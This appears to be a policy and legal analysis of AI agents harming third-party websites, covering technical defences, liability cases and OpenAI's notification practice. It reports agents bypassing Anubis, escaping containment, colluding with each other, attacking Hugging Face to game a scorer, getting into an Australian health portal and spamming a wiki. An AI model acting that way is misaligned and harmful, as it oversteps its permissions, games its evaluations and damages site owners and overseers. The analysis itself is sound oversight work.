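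The limit on processor time assumes that an ordinary page takes 0.02 seconds and a heavy query takes one second. Ordinary pages stay far below the limit, but each address can run only one heavy query every 10 seconds. This would have suited Wikimedia's query service, where engineers counting requests missed a scraper during the May outage. It is often impossible to tell how much processor time a query will take until it has run, so the server has to estimate the time beforehand, or count it afterwards and refuse the next query if the address is over the limit.

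A site-wide request limit protects the server but not visitors' access to it. With 520 requests arriving and a limit of 100, the site refuses about four in five, whoever sent them. It can reserve some capacity, for established members for example, but newcomers must still compete with agents for the rest.

A well-behaved program waits before retrying a refused request. Chen and colleagues sent refusals with a Retry-After header specifying ten seconds, and none of the fetchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI waited that long and tried again. Anthropic's gave up, which does the site no harm. OpenAI's retried too soon after one kind of error and gave up after the other. xAI's typically sent six overlapping requests for each question regardless of the server's response, and it sent between 4 and 14 when a page didn't exist or was off limits.

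### Puzzles and proof of work

A CAPTCHA asks the visitor to do something that is easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out pictures. Kim and colleagues note that recent AI makes these puzzles easy to solve, and *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that people have long been able to pay a service to solve them. *NGCaptcha* (2025) uses optical illusions and predicts that they will defeat AI models "for a considerable time", but similar predictions have often been wrong.

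The puzzles also exclude people. Someone who uses a screen reader, which reads pages aloud, can't pick out pictures, so the site has to offer a second test, often a sound clip. Sound clips don't help people who can neither see nor hear well, and bots can use software to transcribe the speech.

A proof-of-work check tests the visitor's machine instead. The server sends a random string, and the browser has to find a number that, combined with the string, produces a hash (a short code computed from the text) starting with a set number of zeros. The browser has to try one number after another because there is no known shortcut, but the server can check the answer with a single computation. In NGCaptcha, which combines this check with its picture puzzle, the work takes about one to two seconds.

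The best-known version is Anubis, a free program that an owner places in front of a site. Its developer writes in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that it stops the most common scrapers because they can't run the JavaScript that the check needs. It lets through any scraper that solves the check, since that scraper is functionally a browser. Anubis therefore works well against simple bulk scrapers but poorly against agents, which often control a real browser. *Who does Anubis actually stop?* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how an AI assistant, blocked by Anubis from an archive of Linux kernel discussions, wrote a program to get past it.

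The check is also cheap for a determined scraper. If each of the 2.04 million addresses that reached lux's small code server in one day had needed its own 1.5-second check, the checks would have taken about 850 hours of processor time, or 34 dollars at an assumed four cents an hour. A visitor who passes once and then fetches many pages pays even less per page. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes the same problem for its own kind of test.

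Raising the difficulty hurts people first. Each extra zero makes the work 16 times harder, so six zeros take about 16.8 million tries on average. An anonymous commenter, semiquaver, reported that a site requiring six zeros took an iPhone 17 about 180 seconds at 100,000 tries a second, which is plausible because the expected time at that rate is 168 seconds. The commenter then wrote faster code for the same phone that made 200 million tries a second, which would finish in under a tenth of a second.

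Anubis is getting a new check that needs a lot of memory for each attempt, according to Iaso's *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*. This should narrow the gap between fast and slow hardware, because speed helps less when memory is the bottleneck. Site owners can also reserve the check for visitors who look moderately suspicious.

At normal settings most people never notice the check, and most browsers released since 2022 can pass it, according to Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, which quotes 404 Media. It needs no eyesight or steady hand, so it is easier for disabled visitors than a picture puzzle. It shuts out people who have old devices, turn JavaScript off, or use reading software that fetches pages without a full browser.

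### Blocking cloud addresses

A site owner can look up which company holds each visitor's IP address and block the cloud providers, since few people browse from a rented server. On DseWiki, blocking Microsoft's cloud would have left only about 250 of the agents' edits, which the moderator could have dealt with in about four hours at a minute each.

DseWiki's block might not have stopped the agents, though. Some were already discussing Tor, and others were reaching sites through scanners and archives. They could also have moved to another wiki without such a block, and its operators would then have had to clean up after them.

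Other traffic doesn't come from the cloud. Chen and colleagues traced xAI's requests to more than a thousand networks. In a random sample of 100, 38 came from hosting companies, so a cloud block would have missed the other 62. Blocking the home connection of a customer who runs an agent also blocks the customer's family.

Blocking cloud addresses also blocks people who use a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through its own servers, and companies that send their staff's traffic through the cloud. It affects researchers and small archives as well, since they often run their programs on rented servers. An owner can spare most of these users by letting cloud addresses read but not post. On DseWiki, where the damage came from writing, this narrower block would have protected the site almost as well.

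### Closing registration and approving posts

Closing registration, as RubyGems did in May, stops new accounts, but agents can still use the accounts they already have. Smaller batches of packages followed at RubyGems, so the closure at most delayed further uploads, and it kept new programmers from signing up. On a site that lets anyone post without an account, as many old wikis do, closing registration doesn't stop agents from posting.

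Holding every post until a person approves it is slower but more thorough. It would have been especially useful against the DseWiki agents, which needed other agents to read their posts as crib sheets, because only the moderator can see a post in the queue.

The usual objection to holding posts for approval is the moderator's time, which depends on how busy the site is. At DseWiki's normal pace, its moderator would have had two decisions a year to make. In the worst week there would have been 13,000. Rejecting them at five seconds each would have taken 18 hours, but the moderator could have left them in the queue, because none of them would have been public. A busy forum can't leave its queue waiting, since members would leave if their replies appeared a day late. It could hold only a newcomer's first few posts, but an agent that writes a harmless first post will get through.

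Approval also fails when posts are good enough to fool a tired reader. According to The Wikipedian, one of TomWikiAssist's articles would have passed a casual review. The person who refuses a submission can also become a target, as Scott Shambaugh did after he turned down MJ Rathbun's code.

Some old sites run software that accepts changes through ordinary page requests. A simpler defence for them is to alter the software so that it accepts changes only through POST requests. This would have stopped agents that could read the wiki but not send POST requests, provided somebody there still understood its code.

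### Bans on large platforms

Large platforms can threaten to take away accounts that their customers value. According to Pattison and colleagues, Nikita Bier, head of product at X, threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style automated access. They also list Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms of service restrict automated access, and Amazon has gone to court over one shopping agent. A ban shifts the burden to the operator. It can deter someone with years of contacts on X, but it has hardly any effect on an operator who can discard one account and open another.

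eBay recently banned third-party shopping bots. In early October Alex Wennerberg, a software engineer, was trying out an invitation-only AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings appeared on his eBay account in quick succession. eBay concluded that somebody had broken in. It removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account, as told in Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026). Wennerberg called the situation "complete Wild West".

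eBay's mistake was an understandable one. A thief with a stolen password and an assistant with a borrowed one both log in correctly and then act faster than the owner ever did. The email even advised Wennerberg to consider running antivirus software.

Gazetteer SF reports that some users are still finding ways round the bans. Pattison and colleagues describe the general method, in which an agent takes over a browser where its user is already logged in, or uses login cookies the user gives it. The platform then sees a known customer on a known account. It can look for inhuman speed or the traits used in fingerprinting, but stricter checks will more often lock out people who type fast or use software to fill in forms.

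Pattison and colleagues object that platforms seldom distinguish malicious bots from agents that a customer has authorised. They want restrictions to address a concrete harm by the least restrictive means. eBay, for example, might cap how many listings an account can add in an hour, which would treat Wennerberg's assistant the same as a human seller in a hurry. This approach would matter most to people who can't easily use the site themselves, such as someone who cannot handle a mouse and might reasonably send an agent to fill in a form.

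Platforms have good reasons for some of these rules, because an agent that misreads its instructions can sell the wrong thing to a real buyer. A ban on all agents is much easier to write than a rule that bans only the careless ones.

### Archives and researchers

Site owners who want to keep AI companies out rarely mean to keep out libraries. But robots.txt rules name programs, and *terms.txt* (2026) cites a warning that owners reacting to commercial training crawlers also block archives and researchers. More than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare classifies come from bots with more than one purpose, so a rule against AI training can also remove a site from search results. Newer permission files are meant to be more precise.

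Some site owners set out exceptions in writing. SourceHut, a small company that hosts programmers' code, allows automated collection for search engines, open-access research and archives, but forbids it for training AI without permission. According to DeVault (2025), the software must also identify its operator and must not slow the service for others. These conditions are sensible, but only visitors who read them and tell the truth will meet them.

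Technical defences block research more often than site owners may realise. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an automated browser that labelled itself as ordinary Chrome, and 1,487 of the sites (15 per cent) did not return a normal page. The researchers had to exclude these sites from their study of how sites block AI. Anubis can also keep out the Internet Archive unless the site owner lists it as an exception.

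A mistaken block can keep affecting a site after the owner removes it. Chen and colleagues made test pages return an error, then repaired them. In tests running up to about 11 hours, Anthropic's service didn't fetch the repaired pages again and kept reporting that they were broken. A site that blocks too much for ten minutes could therefore be missing from some chatbots' answers for the rest of the day.

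### Why small sites have the least choice

Much of the burden of a defence is the time it takes to choose it, install it and repair what it breaks, and that time hardly depends on how many visitors a site has. If a check takes 20 hours to set up, that is a fraction of a second per daily visitor for a platform with a million of them, but 24 minutes per daily visitor for a wiki with 50. On the wiki, a volunteer probably does this work on weekends.

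Small sites can also have a lot to scrape. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, runs on fairly modest servers but holds more than 750,000 articles, comments and other items, and hundreds of thousands of archived emails. A program that repeatedly downloads all of it to check for changes creates far more traffic than LWN's readers do.

Free tools help only if they work with a site's existing servers. Cea (2025), in *HELP*, asked other users of the Mercurial code-storage system how to handle scrapers that arrived from thousands of addresses at a time and made requests that took a lot of computing to answer. Cea knew about Anubis, but it didn't integrate well with the servers. The other common defence is to put a company such as Cloudflare in front of the site, which sends every reader's traffic through that company. The company also makes some decisions for the owner through its default settings.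 According to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), one large network now blocks bots that it classes as agents on advertising pages of new sites unless the owner changes the setting.

Many people who publish online have no server to configure. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. They also checked the services that host artists' websites. Four gave customers no way to change the file, and only the paid version of Wix let customers edit it freely. Squarespace has a simple switch for asking AI crawlers to stay away. Only 49 of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on, although 75 per cent of the artists surveyed said they would like to keep such crawlers out. Squarespace tells customers that their site "won't be scanned" to train AI models, but the switch only adds a request to robots.txt.

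## Who is liable for what an agent does to someone else's site?

A site owner whose defences fail can try to recover the loss in court. Legislators and judges made most of the relevant law with hackers, spammers and scrapers in mind, so the owner has to show that it also covers an agent's conduct. The main claims are violation of computer-misuse statutes, trespass to property, breach of the site's terms, and negligence. The leading cases about agents are in California, where OpenAI and Perplexity, the maker of the Comet browser, have their headquarters.

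### What an owner has to prove

The main American computer-misuse statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, an owner must usually show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information from it, and caused losses of at least 5,000 dollars within a year. Those losses can include the cost of investigating and repairing the system. Courts have narrowed what "without authorization" means. Pattison and colleagues cite the Supreme Court's 2021 *Van Buren* decision, under which the test is whether someone entered a part of a computer that was closed to them, and *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, which they read as protecting access to pages that need no login.

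California's statute, the CDAFA, covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes it to be accessed. It sets no minimum loss and allows a court to award legal fees, so it suits a small site better.

Trespass to chattels protects movable property, such as a server. The owner must show that somebody intentionally interfered with the server and damaged or impaired it. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped an auction aggregator whose crawler accounted for about 1.5 per cent of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later, in *Intel v. Hamidi*, California's Supreme Court rejected Intel's claim against a former employee who had emailed tens of thousands of its staff, because the emails had not harmed the servers. The court did not count the staff time Intel lost, including time spent blocking the emails, as damage to its computers.

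A claim for breach of terms is a contract claim, so the site owner must first show that the other side agreed to the terms. Ticking a box when opening an account usually counts as agreement, but reading a page with a link to the terms at the bottom often doesn't. The contract binds the person or company that accepted it, not the agent.

Negligence doesn't require intent. The site's owner must show that the defendant had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm for which courts award damages. The last condition is a serious obstacle because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage.

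The table applies these routes to three things agents have done.

| | One unwanted wiki edit | A flood of lawful requests | Entry past a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer misuse | Weak, since the wiki invites edits | Weak if every page is public | Strongest route, if a person intended it |
| Trespass | Fails, since the server is unharmed | Strongest route, if the site slowed or crashed | Needs damage to the system |
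| Site's terms | Needs an agreement, and the loss is tiny | Possible if the operator agreed to a limit | Possible if the operator had an account |
| Negligence | Almost no loss to claim | Possible, but the loss may be purely financial | Possible if the containment was careless |

DseWiki received about 17,000 agent edits, but that volume adds little to a trespass claim because a server can easily store that many short texts. The burden fell on the moderator, and *Hamidi* excluded much the same kind of loss. The edits may have become unauthorised once the moderator began deleting them, though deleting an edit is a less clear refusal than blocking an account or requiring a password.

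When requests flood a site, it is hard to prove who caused the damage. The Wikimedia Foundation's query service was clearly harmed in May 2026, but several scrapers were active, and each operator could argue that the service would have failed even without its requests. The eBay court partly avoided this problem by considering what would happen if other companies copied the crawler. *Hamidi* made that argument harder to use in California without evidence of real or threatened impairment.

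A refusal can also be ambiguous. When a firewall stopped agents at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they got the same file from an open test server. The institute could argue that it had already refused them access through the firewall. The agents' operator could reply that, under *Van Buren*, nothing blocked access through the test server. Agents at RubyGems tried to collect other people's credentials, which is much harder to defend, but the attempt apparently failed and so caused little loss to claim.

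### Amazon and the customer's agent

Amazon's suit against Perplexity tests whether a site may refuse an agent that its customer has sent. Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the customer's computer and includes an assistant that can shop through the customer's Amazon account. According to Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest*, the assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step.

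Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It alleged that Perplexity had disguised its AI shopping agent as a human user to get past Amazon's barriers and had ignored repeated requests to stop. Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor whose agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

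On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon's claim and temporarily barred the agent from the store, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 2016 that users' permission was not enough for a company to keep entering their Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

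On appeal, Perplexity argued that its own computers never entered Amazon's, and compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers were directing the agent, so the agent's actions were Perplexity's. A Reuters report on Stockopedia quotes Judge Eric Tung at the hearing: "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy." He suggested the analogy of a customer giving Perplexity a key and Perplexity going in.

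The Ninth Circuit chose a different analogy on 4 August and lifted the ban. It concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that the customer had accessed Amazon's computers through it (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability, and courts are supposed to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. They reached the same result under the CDAFA.

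The court left that ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since amended its claims in the lower court. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). That would fit the appeal ruling, since an employee who uses the tool for work is presumably acting for Perplexity. By 1 December the judge had cut some claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026).

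Amazon may still try to block the agent, and the appeals court said expressly that Amazon could regulate its users through its terms. Enforcing those terms would mean acting against its own customers, however, which a shop has good reason to avoid. The court also left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, which includes trespass and negligence. But Amazon probably can't use the hacking statutes against the maker of an agent that runs on the customer's machine.

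Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's account, sees a conflict here. Amazon had made its wishes clear, and site owners need a legal way to keep out hostile traffic. But if every site could create legal liability by writing a ban, ordinary users would have to check the terms of each site they visited. I think the court was right to keep a criminal statute out of a dispute over the software a shop's customers use.

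The ruling helps a developer much less when it runs agents for its own purposes. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who accesses the site, then OpenAI accessed the sites its test agents reached, because no customer had sent them. An agent like Meta's Muse, which acts for a customer from a virtual machine in a data centre, falls somewhere between, and the court did not rule on that kind of agent.

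### When nobody meant to break in

A court could find that OpenAI used the tool without finding that OpenAI intended the tool to enter a particular computer. At the hearing in Amazon's case, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" If an agent is only a tool, its own reasoning can't count as the intent that the statute requires of a person.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the difficulty most clearly. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, and some of them had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, and on 11 July they gained control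 of some of its servers. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, more than to steal answers. The investigators, from METR and Redwood, also found that the agents described the attack in their reasoning as out of scope and unethical, but joined in anyway, partly because they expected it to help the others.

A person who reasoned like that would have had the intent that hacking laws require. OpenAI's staff had assigned the test, but no one has shown that they told an agent to attack another company. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), notes that the main British offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, also requires a person to intend unauthorised access. The firm sees a possible gap in the law where a company is reckless or negligent in releasing such a system.

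In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He said he had not meant to cause damage, but a US appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the program to enter computers without permission. OpenAI intended its July agents to stay inside a closed environment, so the Morris ruling does not settle their case.

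If a developer learns on Monday that its agents are writing to a stranger's wiki and lets them continue until Friday, it would struggle to argue that it acted without knowledge after Monday. The date OpenAI learned about DseWiki is therefore legally important. If its staff first saw the wiki on 21 June and stopped the agents the next day, as the researchers suspect, its position is better than if they had known since May. OpenAI would still need to explain why the agents returned in July.

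### The suits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face has indicated that it won't sue. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that had not been hacked, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided that "somebody" should sue after Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST wants a court order to stop OpenAI's technology from entering other people's computers without permission.

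LASST says OpenAI broke the CDAFA and brings the claim under California's unfair competition law. A private plaintiff under that law must have lost money or property, which is a difficulty for LASST because no agent attacked it. But the state's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to deal with a threat to its mission, so LASST may still meet it.

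The complaint also relies on the newer section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which has applied since 1 January and bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). The section matters here because OpenAI has described the attack as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). But the section only removes a defence, so LASST still has to prove a breach of the CDAFA, including that OpenAI acted knowingly.

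California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the larger suit on 16 November, for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires proof that anyone intended an agent to break in. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safe testing misled the public. The state also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

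OpenAI called LASST's suit "completely without merit". In response to California's suit, OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also says it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. The state disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

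The newsletter Big Technology gives some support to the point about other labs, listing cases in which models from Google, Meta and Anthropic also got into real companies' systems during tests. In a negligence case, common practice helps to show what care is reasonable, but a whole industry can be careless. Most of these companies disclosed their cases after the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosures are poor evidence of what OpenAI should have expected beforehand. California relies instead on OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade.

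No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of 2,500 dollars per violation from each defendant, and any profits from the alleged misconduct. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total 400,000 dollars, less than OpenAI says it spends on its own investigation each day. A court could count many more violations, for example by treating each misleading statement separately. Penalties go to public funds, so site owners would benefit mainly from the court order California wants, if it led to tighter containment.

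### Should developers pay even when they were careful?

In autumn 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued that agents are products and that their makers should pay for the damage the agents cause. He and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

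*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for "strict developer liability", but the bill is less strict than that because a developer with reasonable safeguards would have a defense. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its agents cause however careful it was. The bill would still make intent less of an obstacle, because recklessness or missing safeguards would be enough for liability. It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to the thousands of ordinary posts on DseWiki.

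One argument for strict liability is that the developer has nearly all the evidence. To prove carelessness, a site owner needs the agents' instructions, the design of the test and the monitoring records. California says it has struggled to get such material with subpoenas, and a volunteer who runs a site would do no better. Even with the records, a court might not know what careful supervision looks like. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor them.

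Strict liability also affects how many agents a developer runs. Suppose spending 1 million dollars on containment would cut the yearly damage to other people's sites from 3 million dollars to 500,000. Either rule gives the developer a reason to spend the million. A developer that does so has taken reasonable care under negligence law, so the site owners bear the remaining 500,000. If the developer then doubles its test runs, the remaining damage doubles to 1 million, and the developer pays for the increase only under strict liability.

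The argument is weaker when someone other than the developer runs the agent. MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so no single developer could see everything it did, and the developer of a model that people download may see nothing at all. Holding these developers liable for every misuse would probably make them restrict careful users too, and hobbyists held strictly liable often couldn't pay the judgment.

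Strict liability might also discourage companies from finding and disclosing incidents. OpenAI searched its records and notified outside organisations, and a company that had to pay for each incident it found would have a reason to search less thoroughly. Heavier penalties for concealment could offset this, but only if outsiders could detect the concealment. President Trump objects more broadly that new restrictions on AI could hold back American technology.

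Strict liability seems best justified for a developer's own training and testing, where the developer is also the operator, chooses the task and safeguards, and benefits from the run. Limiting it to those runs would cover the DseWiki and Hugging Face cases without making developers strictly liable for harm caused by every hobbyist's agent.

Other proposals avoid that choice. Senators have discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, 2026). Krishnan reports that the Senate hearing on agents ended without agreement on what to do next.

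### Losses too small to sue over

Nobody is likely to sue over the hours the DseWiki moderator spent deleting pages, the time Wikipedia's editors spent checking an agent's articles, or a few extra dollars on a small site's server bill, but these losses are real. Big Technology reports that OpenAI has said its agents altered outside websites in ways that sometimes required cleanup.

Helmut Leitner said the work on DseWiki took hours, but not how many. If it took ten, at $25 an hour, the loss would be $250, which might not pay for one hour of a lawyer's time. Reaching the CFAA's $5,000 minimum would take 200 hours at that rate, and a court might decide that unpaid work isn't a financial loss. Leitner hosts the wiki from Austria, so he would also have to work out which country's courts could hear the claim.

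Many small site owners could in theory sue together, but they would need similar facts. Agents posted on one site, overloaded another and only read a third, and for many of the sites nobody has established whose agents they were. A group limited to sites where OpenAI has admitted responsibility would be easier to form, though the members' losses might still not cover the cost of the case.

The programmers shut out of RubyGems in May and the people whose Wikimedia queries timed out would find it even harder to bring a claim under any of the four routes, because they did not own the servers and had usually paid nothing for the service.

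## What does a developer owe the owners of affected sites?

Most of the site owners in these cases will never go to court, so they depend largely on the developer to tell them about the agents' visits. An owner who wants to check a site needs to know when agents came, what they tried and which network addresses they used. The owner needs this information soon, because many servers delete their logs after a few weeks or months. A developer that records its agents' tool calls has nearly all of it.

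OpenAI's speed in passing it on varied enormously in 2026, as three incidents show.

| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the owner heard from OpenAI | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 10 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | 23 September, from the prime minister |
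| DseWiki | May to July | Weeks before 4 September, according to Reuters' sources | The wiki's host had heard nothing by 9 September | 4 September, from researchers and Reuters |

### One day for Hugging Face

OpenAI gave its quickest notice to Hugging Face, the victim of its worst incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI notified Hugging Face and announced its own part in the break-in. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion, so it mainly learned from the notice which company was responsible.

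The single day runs from when OpenAI's staff made the connection, but there had been earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on one of OpenAI's servers, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who dealt with a server failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

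On 29 July OpenAI said its agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, which it did not name (Quartz, 2026). It said it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in.

The report of 26 August did not mention DseWiki. In the accompanying post, OpenAI described agents that left notes for one another in outside systems during training, and gave an invented web address containing answers as an example. If Reuters' sources were right that company officials had known about DseWiki for weeks by 4 September, OpenAI probably knew about it when it published the post. Readers learned that OpenAI's agents sometimes wrote to other people's systems, but the people who ran those systems had no way to tell that theirs were affected.

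### Why nobody wrote to the wiki

OpenAI explained the difference in treatment in the statement of 5 September that Engadget reproduced. It said that misalignment at Hugging Face had harmed the security of other organisations, so it followed the usual procedure for a security incident. It had historically treated other misalignment as a research question and written about it in publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. It placed the wiki in that group. It also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use.

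The lack of an industry standard may explain why the public did not hear about DseWiki, but it doesn't explain why the wiki's host did not. The developer could have emailed the host without a standard or a public announcement. Researchers may reasonably ask whether an incident teaches them anything new about a model, but the moderator has to delete the pages either way.

OpenAI could fairly argue against reporting a single test edit on a practice page, because its agents visit a huge number of sites and a notice for every stray post would itself be a nuisance. That argument has little force for a site that received about 17,000 edits.

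On 9 September, Reuters asked OpenAI whether it was contacting site owners, and the company did not answer directly. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, had still not heard from the company. That day Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the agents' campaign to evade safeguards was "more sprawling and significant" than the company had disclosed.

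### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, around the time the wiki case began, an OpenAI model in training or testing got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website about the national health insurance system. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI described the information as aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Neither the company nor the government has found evidence that the agent saw any patient's records.

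OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, during a review it began after the Hugging Face break-in. It told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Staff checked that inbox only once a day, the AFP news agency reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*.

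The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the case public on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. He had spoken to Altman that day, and told reporters that the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way. OpenAI told Fortune that it gave no notice for three months because it had not known. That explains the first eight weeks, but not the nearly four weeks between the discovery in mid-August and the email.

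The agency may have lost evidence because of the extra weeks. A server that keeps its logs for 60 days would still have had the entries for 18 June in mid-August, but would have deleted them well before 10 September.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* names three other agencies that waited: New South Wales's crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI sent the four notices between 10 and 24 September. One task behind the visits was to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions. Bot Mutiny later counted a sixth Australian government site whose owner had received a notice.

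OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised a task force with independent Australian members, which will focus on how companies should notify and work with governments, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*. The company also offered credits and technical help for Australia's cyber defences. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

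Kwon's lesson seems right to me. A developer that waits until it fully understands an incident will send a more accurate notice, but the owner has logs that the developer lacks and may be able to settle in an hour what the developer can only guess at. A false alarm usually means only that the owner searches those logs once. Australia also had a prime minister who could raise the matter with Altman in person, an option that a retired software developer who hosts wikis doesn't have.

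### What OpenAI's notices cover

On 25 September OpenAI said it had notified "dozens" of third parties. The count had passed 100 by 26 September, according to a figure it published on 30 September. OpenAI notifies an organisation when a model has bypassed the organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its service. Misaligned behaviour that harmed a site in some other way can also qualify, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement. Zahn reports that OpenAI leans towards sending a notice when in doubt.

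The company sorts the cases into five categories. The table below describes each one in plain language and gives a known case that fits it.

| Category | What it means | A case that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Access control bypass | Getting past a login, a block or another restriction | The Medicare portal |
| Use of exposed credentials | Using keys or passwords that somebody left in public view | Agents reading US Census data with developer keys they had found |
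| Query or command injection | Hiding an instruction to the server in what looks like ordinary input | The failed attempts on the University of New Mexico's library |
| Access to runtime internals | Reading the inner data of a program while it runs | Agents extracting credentials from Hugging Face's servers |
| Agent spam | Posting on outside sites, which may alter them and require cleanup | DseWiki |

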